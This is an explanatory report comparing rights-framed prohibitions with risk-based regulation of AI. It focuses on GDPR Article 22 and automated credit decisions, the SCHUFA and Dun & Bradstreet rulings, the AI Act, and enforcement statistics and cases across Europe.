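# Rights-Framed Prohibitions as a Way to Govern Advanced AI

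## What is a rights-framed prohibition, and how does it differ from risk-based regulation?

A rights-framed prohibition forbids a use of a technology by giving people a right against it. Risk-based regulation sorts uses by the harm they are likely to cause and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. European data protection law and the European treaty ban on heritable genome editing (changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change) largely follow the rights-based approach. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) compares jurisdictions including the EU, Canada, Brazil and the United States, and finds that the risk-based approach has become the usual choice for AI worldwide.

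European law applies both approaches to automated refusals of credit. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a bank's software rejecting a loan application with no employee reviewing it. There are exceptions, such as when the applicant has explicitly consented, but the applicant does not have to show that the software made a mistake. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency that only calculates a score is also making such a decision itself if lenders draw strongly on that score.

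The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, regulates the same software differently. Its *Annex III* lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses, with an exception for fraud detection, and the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes scores that an agency passes on to a lender. The company that builds the scoring system must look for risks, test the system and reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Once it has met these and the Act's other requirements, it may sell the system. These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act as part of the EU's Digital Omnibus package, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

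Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly reject three in every hundred solvent applicants, and its software wrongly rejects one. The software is an improvement in terms of risk, and a regulator should probably welcome it. But an applicant who has a right not to be rejected by software can still object, and the software's lower error rate does not answer that objection.

### What a legal right contains

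The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) broke rights down into simpler elements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* reports that his scheme is still widely accepted. The element that matters most here is the claim. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. Many laws create duties that are not owed to anyone in particular. The AI Act, for example, requires makers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, but they do not owe the logs to any individual, such as a borrower.

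In the credit case, the applicant holds the claim. The lender bears the duty, and the agency that produced the score may bear it too. The protected interest is less clear. The CJEU described the purpose of Article 22 as protection against the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination, but one might also call the interest one of having a human consider one's case. As a remedy, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority, the independent public body that enforces this law in each country, and then go to court. Hohfeld's definition includes no remedy, so legal systems have to add one, which costs money. Even a right simply to be left alone may be expensive for the state to enforce, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

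Two of Hohfeld's other elements will matter for how long such rights last. A *power* is the ability to change one's own or someone else's legal position. An applicant who explicitly consents to an automated decision exercises a power, because the consent lifts the lender's duty. An *immunity* is the absence of such a power in somebody else. A right in ordinary legislation carries no immunity against the legislature, which can narrow it next year by the same procedure that created it. A right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks with the EU treaties, is much better placed, since ordinary EU legislation cannot remove it. (Hohfeld's fourth element, the privilege, is merely the absence of a duty.)

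Philosophers still disagree about what rights are for. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, while interest theorists hold that it protects the holder's well-being. The dispute matters when a legislature bans something for the sake of people who have not been born, because they cannot control anyone's duties but may well have interests.

### Rights as limits on weighing

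A right would give little protection if a large enough benefit to others could always outweigh it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game because they override ordinary social aims, even good ones such as greater national wealth. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick similarly described rights as side constraints. In the standard example, used in course notes from Pomona College, a sheriff could do more good overall by sacrificing an innocent person, say by framing him to calm a murderous mob. If rights were goals, the sheriff should choose whichever action led to fewer violations in total. For Nozick, the innocent person's rights limit what the sheriff may do, whatever the total. In lending, a side constraint rules out refusal by machine alone even if using the machine would lead to fewer wrongful refusals.

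Theories differ on why people should have such rights. Status theories hold that rights are a fitting response to what a person is, while instrumental theories, such as John Stuart Mill's, justify rights by their good consequences. A legislature can therefore arrive at a rights-framed prohibition by weighing consequences. The prohibition is rights-framed because the legislature justifies and words it as protecting something people hold, so that whoever applies it does not weigh the consequences again in each case.

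Few rights are absolute, in the sense of allowing no exceptions. European human rights law treats the right not to be tortured as absolute. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that everyone also has an absolute right not to be made the victim of a homicidal project. Even that is open to dispute, because many people would think it permissible to kill one person to save a billion. Most legal rights are qualified, meaning that the state may limit them for a legitimate aim if the limit is proportionate.

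1. Does the limit have a basis in law?
2. Does it pursue a legitimate aim?
3. Can it actually advance that aim?
4. Would a milder measure do the job as well?
5. Is the burden on the right in proportion to the benefit?

EU law adds that the limit must leave the essence of the right intact.

The European Union legislature went through a version of this exercise in 2026, when it banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The legislators justified these limits on the grounds that they are prescribed by law and protect dignity, private life and children. They also said the ban was closely tailored, because it leaves out images made with consent and requires only "reasonable and adequate" precautions from makers of tools not intended for non-consensual images. They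 concluded that their own law was proportionate and respected the essence of both freedoms. The passage giving these reasons does not compare the ban with milder measures, and a court hearing a challenge would probably want that comparison.

Qualified rights can therefore be weighed against the benefits of limiting them. But the party that wants to limit the right has to justify the limit, and some limits are unlawful however large the benefit.

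Specificationists instead hold that every right is absolute within precise limits, and that an exception only marks where the right stops. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that this leaves out what we owe to people whose rights give way. If a starving man eats your pie, he may have been entitled to it, but he should still apologise and pay for it if he can. The GDPR fits Thomson's view rather well, because when a lender relies on consent or the needs of a contract, the applicant can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

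### How risk-based regulation works

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Regulation based on this definition starts by identifying the harms a use could cause, estimating their probability and severity, and sorting the use into a tier. The law attaches duties to each tier, and regulators and companies then monitor what happens and revise the earlier judgements.

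The AI Act changes the order somewhat, because the legislature did most of the sorting in advance, into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Companies in the high-risk tier make the finer estimates. Under Article 9, a provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluate those that may arise in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It must eliminate or reduce them by design as far as technically feasible, control what it cannot eliminate, and inform and where necessary train the organisations that will use the system. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and the provider must repeat the process throughout the system's life, using data collected after sale.

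How much risk is acceptable depends on the regulator's aim. Ebers takes four possible aims from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese: to eliminate risk entirely, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or to balance the reduction against its cost. Only the last requires a full account of benefits, which Ebers thinks a truly risk-based law must have.

Risk-based regulation depends on being able to estimate risks. Economists since Frank Knight have distinguished risk, where we can put a probability on an outcome, from uncertainty, where we cannot. Ebers accepts that nobody can reliably assess the risks and benefits of a new technology such as AI in advance, and concludes that the rules must be easy to correct. He leaves open whether a rights-based approach would be better for harms that are hard to quantify.

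Ebers also doubts that risk regulation can protect fundamental rights. He argues that risk comes in degrees, whereas an act either violates a right or does not, and that because risk analysis usually looks at society as a whole, even an immense harm to one individual can disappear in the average. He favours risk-based regulation and wrote the paper with support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, so this concession deserves some weight. However, the contrast is too sharp for qualified rights, because a judge who applies the proportionality test considers how serious an interference is before deciding whether it violates the right. This objection does not affect the point about averages, which is the one the loan applicant's case depends on.

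### Bans, rights and bans inside risk laws

A ban can be based on a right without giving anyone grounds to sue. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, bars interventions aimed at changing the genomes of descendants. Those descendants do not exist when someone breaks the rule, so they cannot sue at that point.

A right that an individual can invoke needs a holder, a forum and a remedy. All three were present in *OQ v Land Hessen*. The applicant complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, and when it rejected her complaint, she took the authority to court. Such a right can also be a ban. The CJEU read Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle", so lenders and agencies can infringe it even if no individual invokes it. This matters because a refused applicant may not know that software made the decision.

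The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act form the top tier of a risk-based law. One of them forbids certain kinds of social scoring, roughly the rating of people by their behaviour or personality with detrimental results. A banned practice can closely resemble one in the next tier. According to the law firm Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), one of the Commission's examples of unacceptable scoring is an insurer that uses people's spending and financial data to decide who may have life insurance, while lawful financial credit scoring is outside the ban. Public authorities do most of the enforcement, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. The Act itself gives individuals few rights. Ebers counts a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and a right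 to an explanation of individual decisions. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, think that affected people can also ask national courts for an injunction, though the Act contains no express right to damages.

These bans are partly rights-framed prohibitions. The European Union legislature defends them as protecting fundamental rights, but the text imposes a duty on those who sell and use AI systems without saying to whom they owe it. The bans also involved little measurement of risk. Ebers complains that the Act lists unacceptable practices but gives no criteria for what makes a risk unacceptable.

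Rights-framed and risk-based rules are therefore best compared provision by provision, because a single statute can contain both. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a chart by an association of privacy professionals, describes the AI Act as product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a law that directly enshrines such rights. Yet the GDPR also requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment when their data processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and to match their security measures to the risk. The AI Act contains outright bans and requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Even a single ban can combine the two approaches. The ban on intimate images depends on whether the person depicted consented, as a right would, but also on whether a company's safeguards were reasonable,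 which is a risk-based test.

### Three tests

*Durability* is how long a rule keeps its content under political, commercial and technical pressure. The evidence includes amendments, new exceptions, postponements, narrow readings by courts, and failed attempts to weaken the rule. A rule that nobody has tried to change offers little evidence of durability. The reasons for a change also matter. The 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also added bans to Article 5, but this does not clearly show that bans are more durable. The legislators attributed the delay to missing technical standards and late national authorities, and a ban can often work without either.

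*Enforceability* is the ability to detect a breach, bring it before a body with power to act, and get it stopped or punished. The evidence for it is complaints, decisions, fines and changes in conduct, and how long they took. OQ, for example, complained in October 2018. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, and the case then had to go back to the German court. A lack of cases is hard to interpret because it can mean either that everyone complies or that nobody is checking for breaches.

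*Capacity to adapt* is a rule's ability to deal with techniques that its drafters did not foresee. Courts can adapt a rule by interpreting it, as the CJEU did when it treated a credit score as a "decision". Legislators can reopen the law themselves or delegate the task, as they did when they gave the Commission power to amend the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. This test is in tension with durability, because the same amendment may be a sensible update or a retreat. An amendment counts as adaptation if it follows a change in the technology or in knowledge of its effects, and counts against the rule's durability if only the lobbying had changed.

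## What does the right against automated decisions forbid?

Article 22 has its origins in France. In November 1974 the French president gave a commission six months to propose ways of reconciling computing with private life and civil liberties, according to the introduction to its report, the *Rapport Tricot* (1975). A government bill followed in 1976. One of its opening articles barred courts and public authorities from assessing anyone's behaviour solely by automated data processing. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, trace today's European rule to that article.

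Parliament extended the rule to private decisions and made it stricter for judges. Under the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a judge assessing someone's behaviour could not rely on an automated profile of that person at all. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The law committee wanted court decisions to remain "certainly fallible, but essentially human", and thought that people should not escape the responsibility of judging one another. Since it accepted that judges make mistakes, a more accurate machine would not have met its concern. A separate article gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

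The legal scholar Bygrave (2000) notes in *Minding the machine* that Portugal and Spain passed similar rules in the early 1990s. By then the European Commission was drafting a data protection directive, a law that tells member states what their national laws must achieve. The Commission's 1990 draft turned the French ban into a right not to be subject to such decisions. The Commission reasoned that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and lose their influence when an institution decides based on their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added the worry that human decision-makers may give software's results too much weight because the results look objective and incontrovertible. Bygrave also reads a concern for human dignity into these explanations.

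The Commission's two reasons support slightly different requirements. If a clerk thought carefully about a file without hearing from the applicant, that would address the concern about deference to machines, but the applicant would still have had no part in the decision.

The directive became law in 1995. Its Article 15 covered decisions that had legal effects on people or significantly affected them, and that rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, because it did not apply if any one of its conditions was missing. Researchers at FIDIS, an EU research project, reported finding no case law on it.

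The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept most of Article 15. It dropped the separate requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects, and it added explicit consent as an exception. The directive had exempted companies from the safeguards if the applicant got the contract they asked for. Bygrave objected that someone who gets a job based on an automated test may have been qualified for a better one. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on the contract exception must offer the safeguards either way, and the automated decision must be *necessary* for the contract.

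The Commission had hoped to cover "measures" as well as decisions. CR-online quotes an example of a measure from Viviane Reding, then an EU commissioner, in which a company markets a cancer drug to someone because of their internet searches. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, still refers to such measures, but Article 22 itself does not.

Recital 71 also calls for sound statistical procedures, fewer errors and protection against discrimination. If these were the only purposes of Article 22, accurate and unbiased software would satisfy it. Celeste and De Gregorio give more weight to the older reasons. In their view, the GDPR puts human dignity above technology and economic efficiency.

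### What the words cover

According to the CJEU, Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define a *decision*. Bygrave argued that an output can be a decision even if the company labels it advice. But he thought a decision must bind its maker to some degree, meaning that the maker is likely to act on it. This test works well when one organisation both runs the software and acts on the result. It is harder to apply to a credit agency, which produces a score for others to act on.

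*Solely* cannot be meant literally, since people write the software. Bygrave's test is whether any person exercised real influence on the outcome. If a manager signs a computer-generated refusal without actively assessing it, the decision is still solely automated. The Commission took much the same view in 1992, writing that an employer should not reject a job-seeker purely on the results of a computerised psychological test. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reviews decisions by national courts and authorities and concludes that human review is rubber-stamping if reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it.

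A *legal effect* changes someone's rights or duties, but *similarly significant* is vaguer. The Commission thought that sending a brochure to people on a computer-selected list did not qualify, while Bygrave thought that charging some visitors to a website higher prices might. A decision can be significant even if it leaves people where they were, as when a firm tests applicants and hires none of them. Bygrave also suggested that feeling insulted at being judged by a machine could sometimes be enough, if a considerable number of other people would find that reaction reasonable.

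Mike's test is whether the decision changes a person's standing within a system. Passing someone over for a single transaction does not meet this test, but a flag or a lower ranking that affects their future opportunities does. The test probably suits work platforms better than lending, because recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of a single online credit application as an example of what the right covers.

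A decision that meets all the conditions is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The CJEU takes these to include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision, which people also have under the other two exceptions.

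These exceptions cover much ordinary business. For many lenders, Article 22 is therefore mainly a duty to have a person available when someone objects to an automated refusal, rather than a ban on such refusals. It also does not guarantee the applicant a different answer. Bygrave wrote that, under the directive, a company facing a successful objection had to re-examine the criteria behind its decision but did not have to change them.

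A good business reason does not exempt a company from the prohibition. Elsewhere, the GDPR lets a company process personal data for its own legitimate interests unless the interests of the person concerned outweigh them. Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that this balancing test does not authorise automated decisions. A bank therefore cannot justify automatic refusals merely by showing that they save more money than they cost applicants.

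### A ban, or a right to object?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 applies by itself or only when somebody invokes it. If it applies by itself, it is a ban. In Hohfeld's terms, a loan applicant then holds a claim from the start, and the lender has a duty not to automate the refusal unless an exception applies. If applicants must invoke it, they have only a power to create that duty by objecting. A lender could then automate all its refusals and respond only to the few applicants who objected.

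The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right to object. It says that people "shall have the right" not to be subject to these decisions, whereas Article 9 of the same regulation says that the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited", so the drafters evidently could have written Article 22 as a ban. The history also supports this reading. Bygrave concluded in 2000 that the directive contained no direct prohibition and left the choice to national legislators. Norway gave people a right to object, while Belgium prohibited the decisions outright. Mike lists Tosoni, as well as Thouvenin and colleagues, as later defenders of the view that people must invoke Article 22 to be protected by it.

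The exceptions fit a ban better than a right to object. Exempting decisions to which someone has explicitly consented would serve little purpose if that person could simply choose not to object. A right to object would also add little to the right to human intervention, which Article 22 grants separately. According to Mike, most scholars read the article as a ban, including Bygrave in later work with Mendoza. The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection, also read it that way in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Mike also argues that if people had to learn of an automated decision and then object to it, the burden would fall mostly on those least able to cope with it.

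In 2023 the CJEU sided with the majority and read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, but it devoted only two sentences of the judgment to this reading. It then noted that the article authorises automated decisions only in the listed cases, and did not discuss the opposing arguments. The ruling makes a considerable difference to companies, which must now identify an exception before they start using a system rather than after the first complaint.

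### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The CJEU settled this dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. It was the court's first ruling on the scope of Article 22 (Cloisters, *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong.

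SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. The agency groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that a person will behave as others in their group did. It would not reveal which characteristics it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that only the lenders made decisions about loans.

The German court that heard OQ's appeal saw a gap in the law that would let a company avoid most of Article 22 by buying its scores from an agency. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision that it could be required to explain. The lender, which had made a decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

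The CJEU closed the gap by finding a decision earlier, when the agency produces the score. It held that a probability value can count as a decision. The processing was automated because this kind of scoring is profiling. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

Under this reasoning, a bank employee who looks at the score cannot take the agency outside Article 22, because the CJEU asks how the agency produced the score, and no human took part in that. The bank's behaviour matters only as evidence of how strongly lenders rely on the score. The judgment uses the term "determining role" but sets no percentage. It also leaves open whether the bank's own refusal is a further automated decision.

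The ruling also did not make credit scoring illegal. It left the German court to decide whether section 31 of Germany's data protection act authorises it. The German court had serious doubts, because that section regulates the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU added that if section 31 were incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically breach the ban.

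### Dun & Bradstreet: what the applicant may know

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out how it was made. The GDPR therefore entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU interpreted this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually made a final ruling that the agency had not told her enough. She still had trouble getting an explanation. The City of Vienna had to enforce the court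 order, according to the law firm Inventa, and the court handling enforcement asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

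The Swedish data protection authority had applied a similar standard to the bank Klarna in 2022. Mike reports that the authority found Klarna's privacy notice inadequate because it listed the types of data used in credit decisions without explaining which circumstances always lead to a refusal.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The right to an explanation is therefore qualified, and Mike notes that partial disclosure may not give someone enough information to check a score for bias or errors.

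Mike's review appeared in June 2026, and for the EU-level law it still relies mainly on these two rulings.

### One loan application, three procedures

Suppose Lena asks a bank for €6,000 to buy a used car. A credit agency's software estimates an 88% chance that she will repay, but the bank requires 92%. She has never missed a payment, but she has moved house three times in two years, which lowered her score. Her legal position depends on how the bank uses the score.

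| The bank's procedure | Before *SCHUFA* | After *SCHUFA* |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below the threshold | The bank makes an automated decision. The agency can say that it only supplied information. | The agency's score is also an automated decision. |
| A clerk follows the score in 99 of 100 cases | The parties can dispute whether the clerk has any real influence. | The agency's score is probably a decision, whatever the clerk does. The bank's own position remains disputable. |
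| A clerk weighs other evidence and often lends despite a low score | Article 22 probably does not apply. | Article 22 probably still does not apply. |

If the bank rejects Lena automatically, it needs an exception. It would probably argue that the automated decision is necessary for the contract, or ask Lena for explicit consent. She could then insist on speaking to a person and explain that she moved because her jobs were short-term. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, she could also expect to learn that her changes of address counted against her, and perhaps that she would have passed if she had moved one time fewer.

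The agency will find it harder to rely on an exception, because it usually has no contract with Lena. Article 22 mentions a contract with "a data controller" (an organisation that decides how and why to process personal data), so the agency might argue that her contract with the bank is enough. The German court in *SCHUFA* looked only for authorisation in national law.

The clerk who nearly always follows the score is the case that *SCHUFA* changed most. Previously, everything turned on the word *solely*, and Lena would have had to find out what the clerk actually did with her file. The rate of agreement alone would not have told her, because a conscientious clerk might agree with a very good score 99 times out of 100. Now the agency's position depends on what happens to people with low scores. (If the bank calculated the score itself, there would be no third party and no gap to close, so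 the argument might well return to whether the clerk had real influence.)

Even a clerk who follows the score in 99 of 100 cases may follow it less often when the score is low. Suppose that 90 of every 100 applicants clear the threshold and the clerk accepts all of them, but also lends to one of the ten who fall below it. The clerk has then refused nine in ten low scorers. The finding in *SCHUFA* was that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and nine in ten fits that description less clearly than 99 in 100.

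A clerk might also weigh other evidence, such as Lena's payslips and rental contracts, and lend to 40 of every 100 people with low scores. The score would then no longer play a determining role. Helbing writes that profiling which does not lead to an automated decision can in principle fall under the GDPR's ordinary balancing test, so the agency could rely on its legitimate interests. Lena would lose the special right to contest the result, although a person would already have considered her case. Nobody can say exactly where the law changes between 1 loan in 100 and 40 in 100.

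Oddly, the agency could send the same score to two banks and make an automated decision in only one case. It may not know which, since that depends on how each bank's staff use the score.

A bank could also split a decision into several automated steps, such as a fraud check, an income filter and a score, none of which determines the outcome alone. Mike argues that such steps should count together if their combined effect on someone's credit or livelihood is significant. This goes further than *SCHUFA*, where a single score was enough to decide almost every case.

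## How well is the right against automated decisions enforced?

People usually have to start GDPR enforcement themselves. Complaints are one of its most important practical drivers, according to the *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), a survey of published fines by the law firm CMS. This is a problem for Article 22, because someone whose application is refused normally cannot see whether anyone at the company read it.

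### From a refusal to a decision

In October 2023, an Austrian man learned from the speed of a refusal that the decision had been automated. A service company had applied on his behalf for electricity and gas from the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him for poor creditworthiness. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), later established that the supplier's software had fetched a score from the credit agency KSV1870 and rejected him because of it. He said his score was 403. A letter from the supplier suggests that its software refused everyone with a score of 400 or above, where higher scores mean worse credit.

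The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decisions of this kind. The supplier's privacy notice did not mention them, and KSV1870 stated in its own notice that its business partners alone made the assessment. If the supplier had programmed a one-day delay between the two emails, the man would have had much less reason to suspect anything. Most potential cases probably end at this point because the person never learns that software made the decision.

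He then requested information from the supplier in December 2023 and from KSV1870 in January 2024. The supplier eventually confirmed that it had relied on the score, but denied that this was an automated decision under Article 22 and referred him to KSV1870's material for an explanation of the logic. KSV1870 listed variables that can enter a score and said the score might support other companies' decisions. The agency's contracts also require its customers to guarantee that they comply with data protection law and to indemnify the agency, according to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*.

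His letters had some effect. In January 2024 the supplier offered him a contract on different terms, but in the twelve weeks since the refusal he had already signed a less favourable one elsewhere. After he threatened in February to sue over incorrect data, KSV1870 rechecked his score by hand and improved it.

He complained to the authority in August 2024, represented by the privacy organisation noyb. In September 2025, nearly two years after the refusal, the authority found that KSV1870 had violated Article 22 because the agency had no contract with him, no law authorised the decision, and he had not consented. KSV1870 objected that it had calculated the score before the *SCHUFA* ruling, but the authority replied that the CJEU's reading of the law applies to earlier conduct too.

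The authority then forbade KSV1870 to use the man's data for scores that feed automated decisions, unless he consents. It gave both companies four weeks to explain properly how the score worked and what it had led to. It imposed no fine, and its prohibition protects only this man, although KSV1870 presumably scores other people in much the same way. noyb (2025) welcomed the decision but noted that it was not final and expected the companies to appeal.

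### When is automation necessary?

The supplier fared better. The authority agreed that the supplier's software had made an automated decision with significant effects, but accepted that this was necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. The authority assumed that a manual credit check would take 30 minutes and calculated that even 6,000 applications would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 18 full-time employees, which it considered economically unreasonable. It also thought that asking new customers to pay in advance would make the supplier less competitive.

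This comes close to letting a company justify automated decisions by the cost of human review, which the GDPR's short list of exceptions seems designed to prevent. It also favours large companies, because a company that receives more applications can more easily show that people could not handle them.

The authority's calculation is also open to challenge, because it counted the work of checking every application by hand, when the people who need protection are mainly those the software refuses. If the software refused one applicant in ten, staff would have to check 600 files a month. At half an hour each, that would take 300 hours, or fewer than two full-time employees. The authority held instead that applicants can ask for human intervention after a refusal, and that the supplier had met this duty by offering the other tariff.

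If other authorities follow this reasoning, Article 22 will restrict credit agencies much more than the companies that buy their scores, because any company with enough customers can argue that it had no practical alternative.

### Fines in Hamburg and Berlin

In its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against a finance company. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company did not give them adequate information when they asked for reasons. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its procedures. The company accepted the fine.

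Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision* records that Berlin's commissioner had also fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 for not explaining an automated credit card refusal. Both authorities penalized the failure to explain a decision, not the automation itself. A poor answer to a customer's letter is easy to prove, but whether automation was necessary is harder to settle because it can depend, as in Austria, on how many staff a company could reasonably employ.

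The blog datenschutz notizen concludes from the Austrian and Hamburg cases that automated credit decisions are now a clear enforcement priority. Two decisions are weak evidence for that. The Hamburg fine is fairly large, however. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892* entry ranks it 253rd of 3,059 fines, which puts it in the largest tenth.

### Drivers and delivery riders

People who work through an app have an advantage over loan applicants, because the same software makes decisions about them every day and they can compare experiences with colleagues. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went directly to court in Amsterdam, which the GDPR allows. According to *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, an analysis by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the district court judged whether a decision significantly affected drivers by considering how sensitive the data was, how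 lasting the effects were, whether they influenced the drivers' behaviour and how much money was at stake.

In 2021 the district court found that Ola had made automated decisions when its software deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classed as invalid. The court rejected a similar claim against Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, because it accepted that Uber employees had reviewed the cases. On the same facts, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the Uber ruling in April 2023. It considered the employees' role little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions.

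In 2021, the Italian authority fined Foodinho, part of the delivery group Glovo, €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million, partly for not checking that their automated management of riders was accurate. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Article 22 does not explicitly require such checks, so the authority was specifying the safeguards itself. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million after again finding that the company had not given riders proper access to human review, so the first fine had evidently not been enough to make it comply.

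### How much enforcement is there?

The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, collects their figures on fines. Its annual report for 2025, EDPB (2026), gives that year's total as €1.146 billion in the text but €1.161 billion in the table of countries. The entries in the table add up to 2,161 fines. National practice varies greatly.

| Authority | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
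|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €139,500 |
| Austria | 58 | €145,590 | €2,510 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €468,953 | €865 |
| All 30 countries | 2,161 | €1,161 million | €537,000 |

Ireland and France account for 88% of the total value of the fines. The French figure may be somewhat too high because, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), French totals can include fines under other privacy laws.

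Estimates of total GDPR fines since 2018 differ. DLA Piper, a law firm, counted €7.1 billion up to January 2026, and CMS counted €6.11 billion up to March 2026. Much of the gap probably comes from a €746 million fine on Amazon. A Luxembourg court upheld the fine in March 2025, but another ruling in March 2026 set it aside and sent the case back to the authority. Large fines can therefore remain uncertain for years after an authority announces them.

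These sums are a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary complaint. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates from EDPB statistics that only 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The share ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands. In Spain, one of the more active countries, people made 15,128 complaints in 2022 and the authority issued 378 fines.

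noyb campaigns for stricter enforcement, and the share of cases that end in a fine is an unflattering measure. Some complaints are unfounded, and authorities can also issue reprimands and orders. The man whom KSV1870 scored won an order that he can use, but his case would count among those without a fine. Still, noyb has a reason for concentrating on fines. In its survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a decision fining their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that fines on other organisations would have some influence too.

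Many complaints end in a settlement, without a finding that anyone broke the law. An older study by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 83% of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended in "amicable resolution", according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*. A settlement may suit the person who complained, but it gives other people affected by the same software no finding to cite.

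Enforcement is also slow. According to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, Austrian law gives the authority six months to decide a complaint, but proceedings often take three years or more, and appeals to the Federal Administrative Court take several more years. KSV1870's case took 13 months, which is quick for Austria. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a complaint that someone made in December 2018 about a credit agency's automated scoring. The Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had not explained the scoring well enough, but only in May 2025, by which time a person who wanted a loan in 2018 had presumably found another lender or given up.

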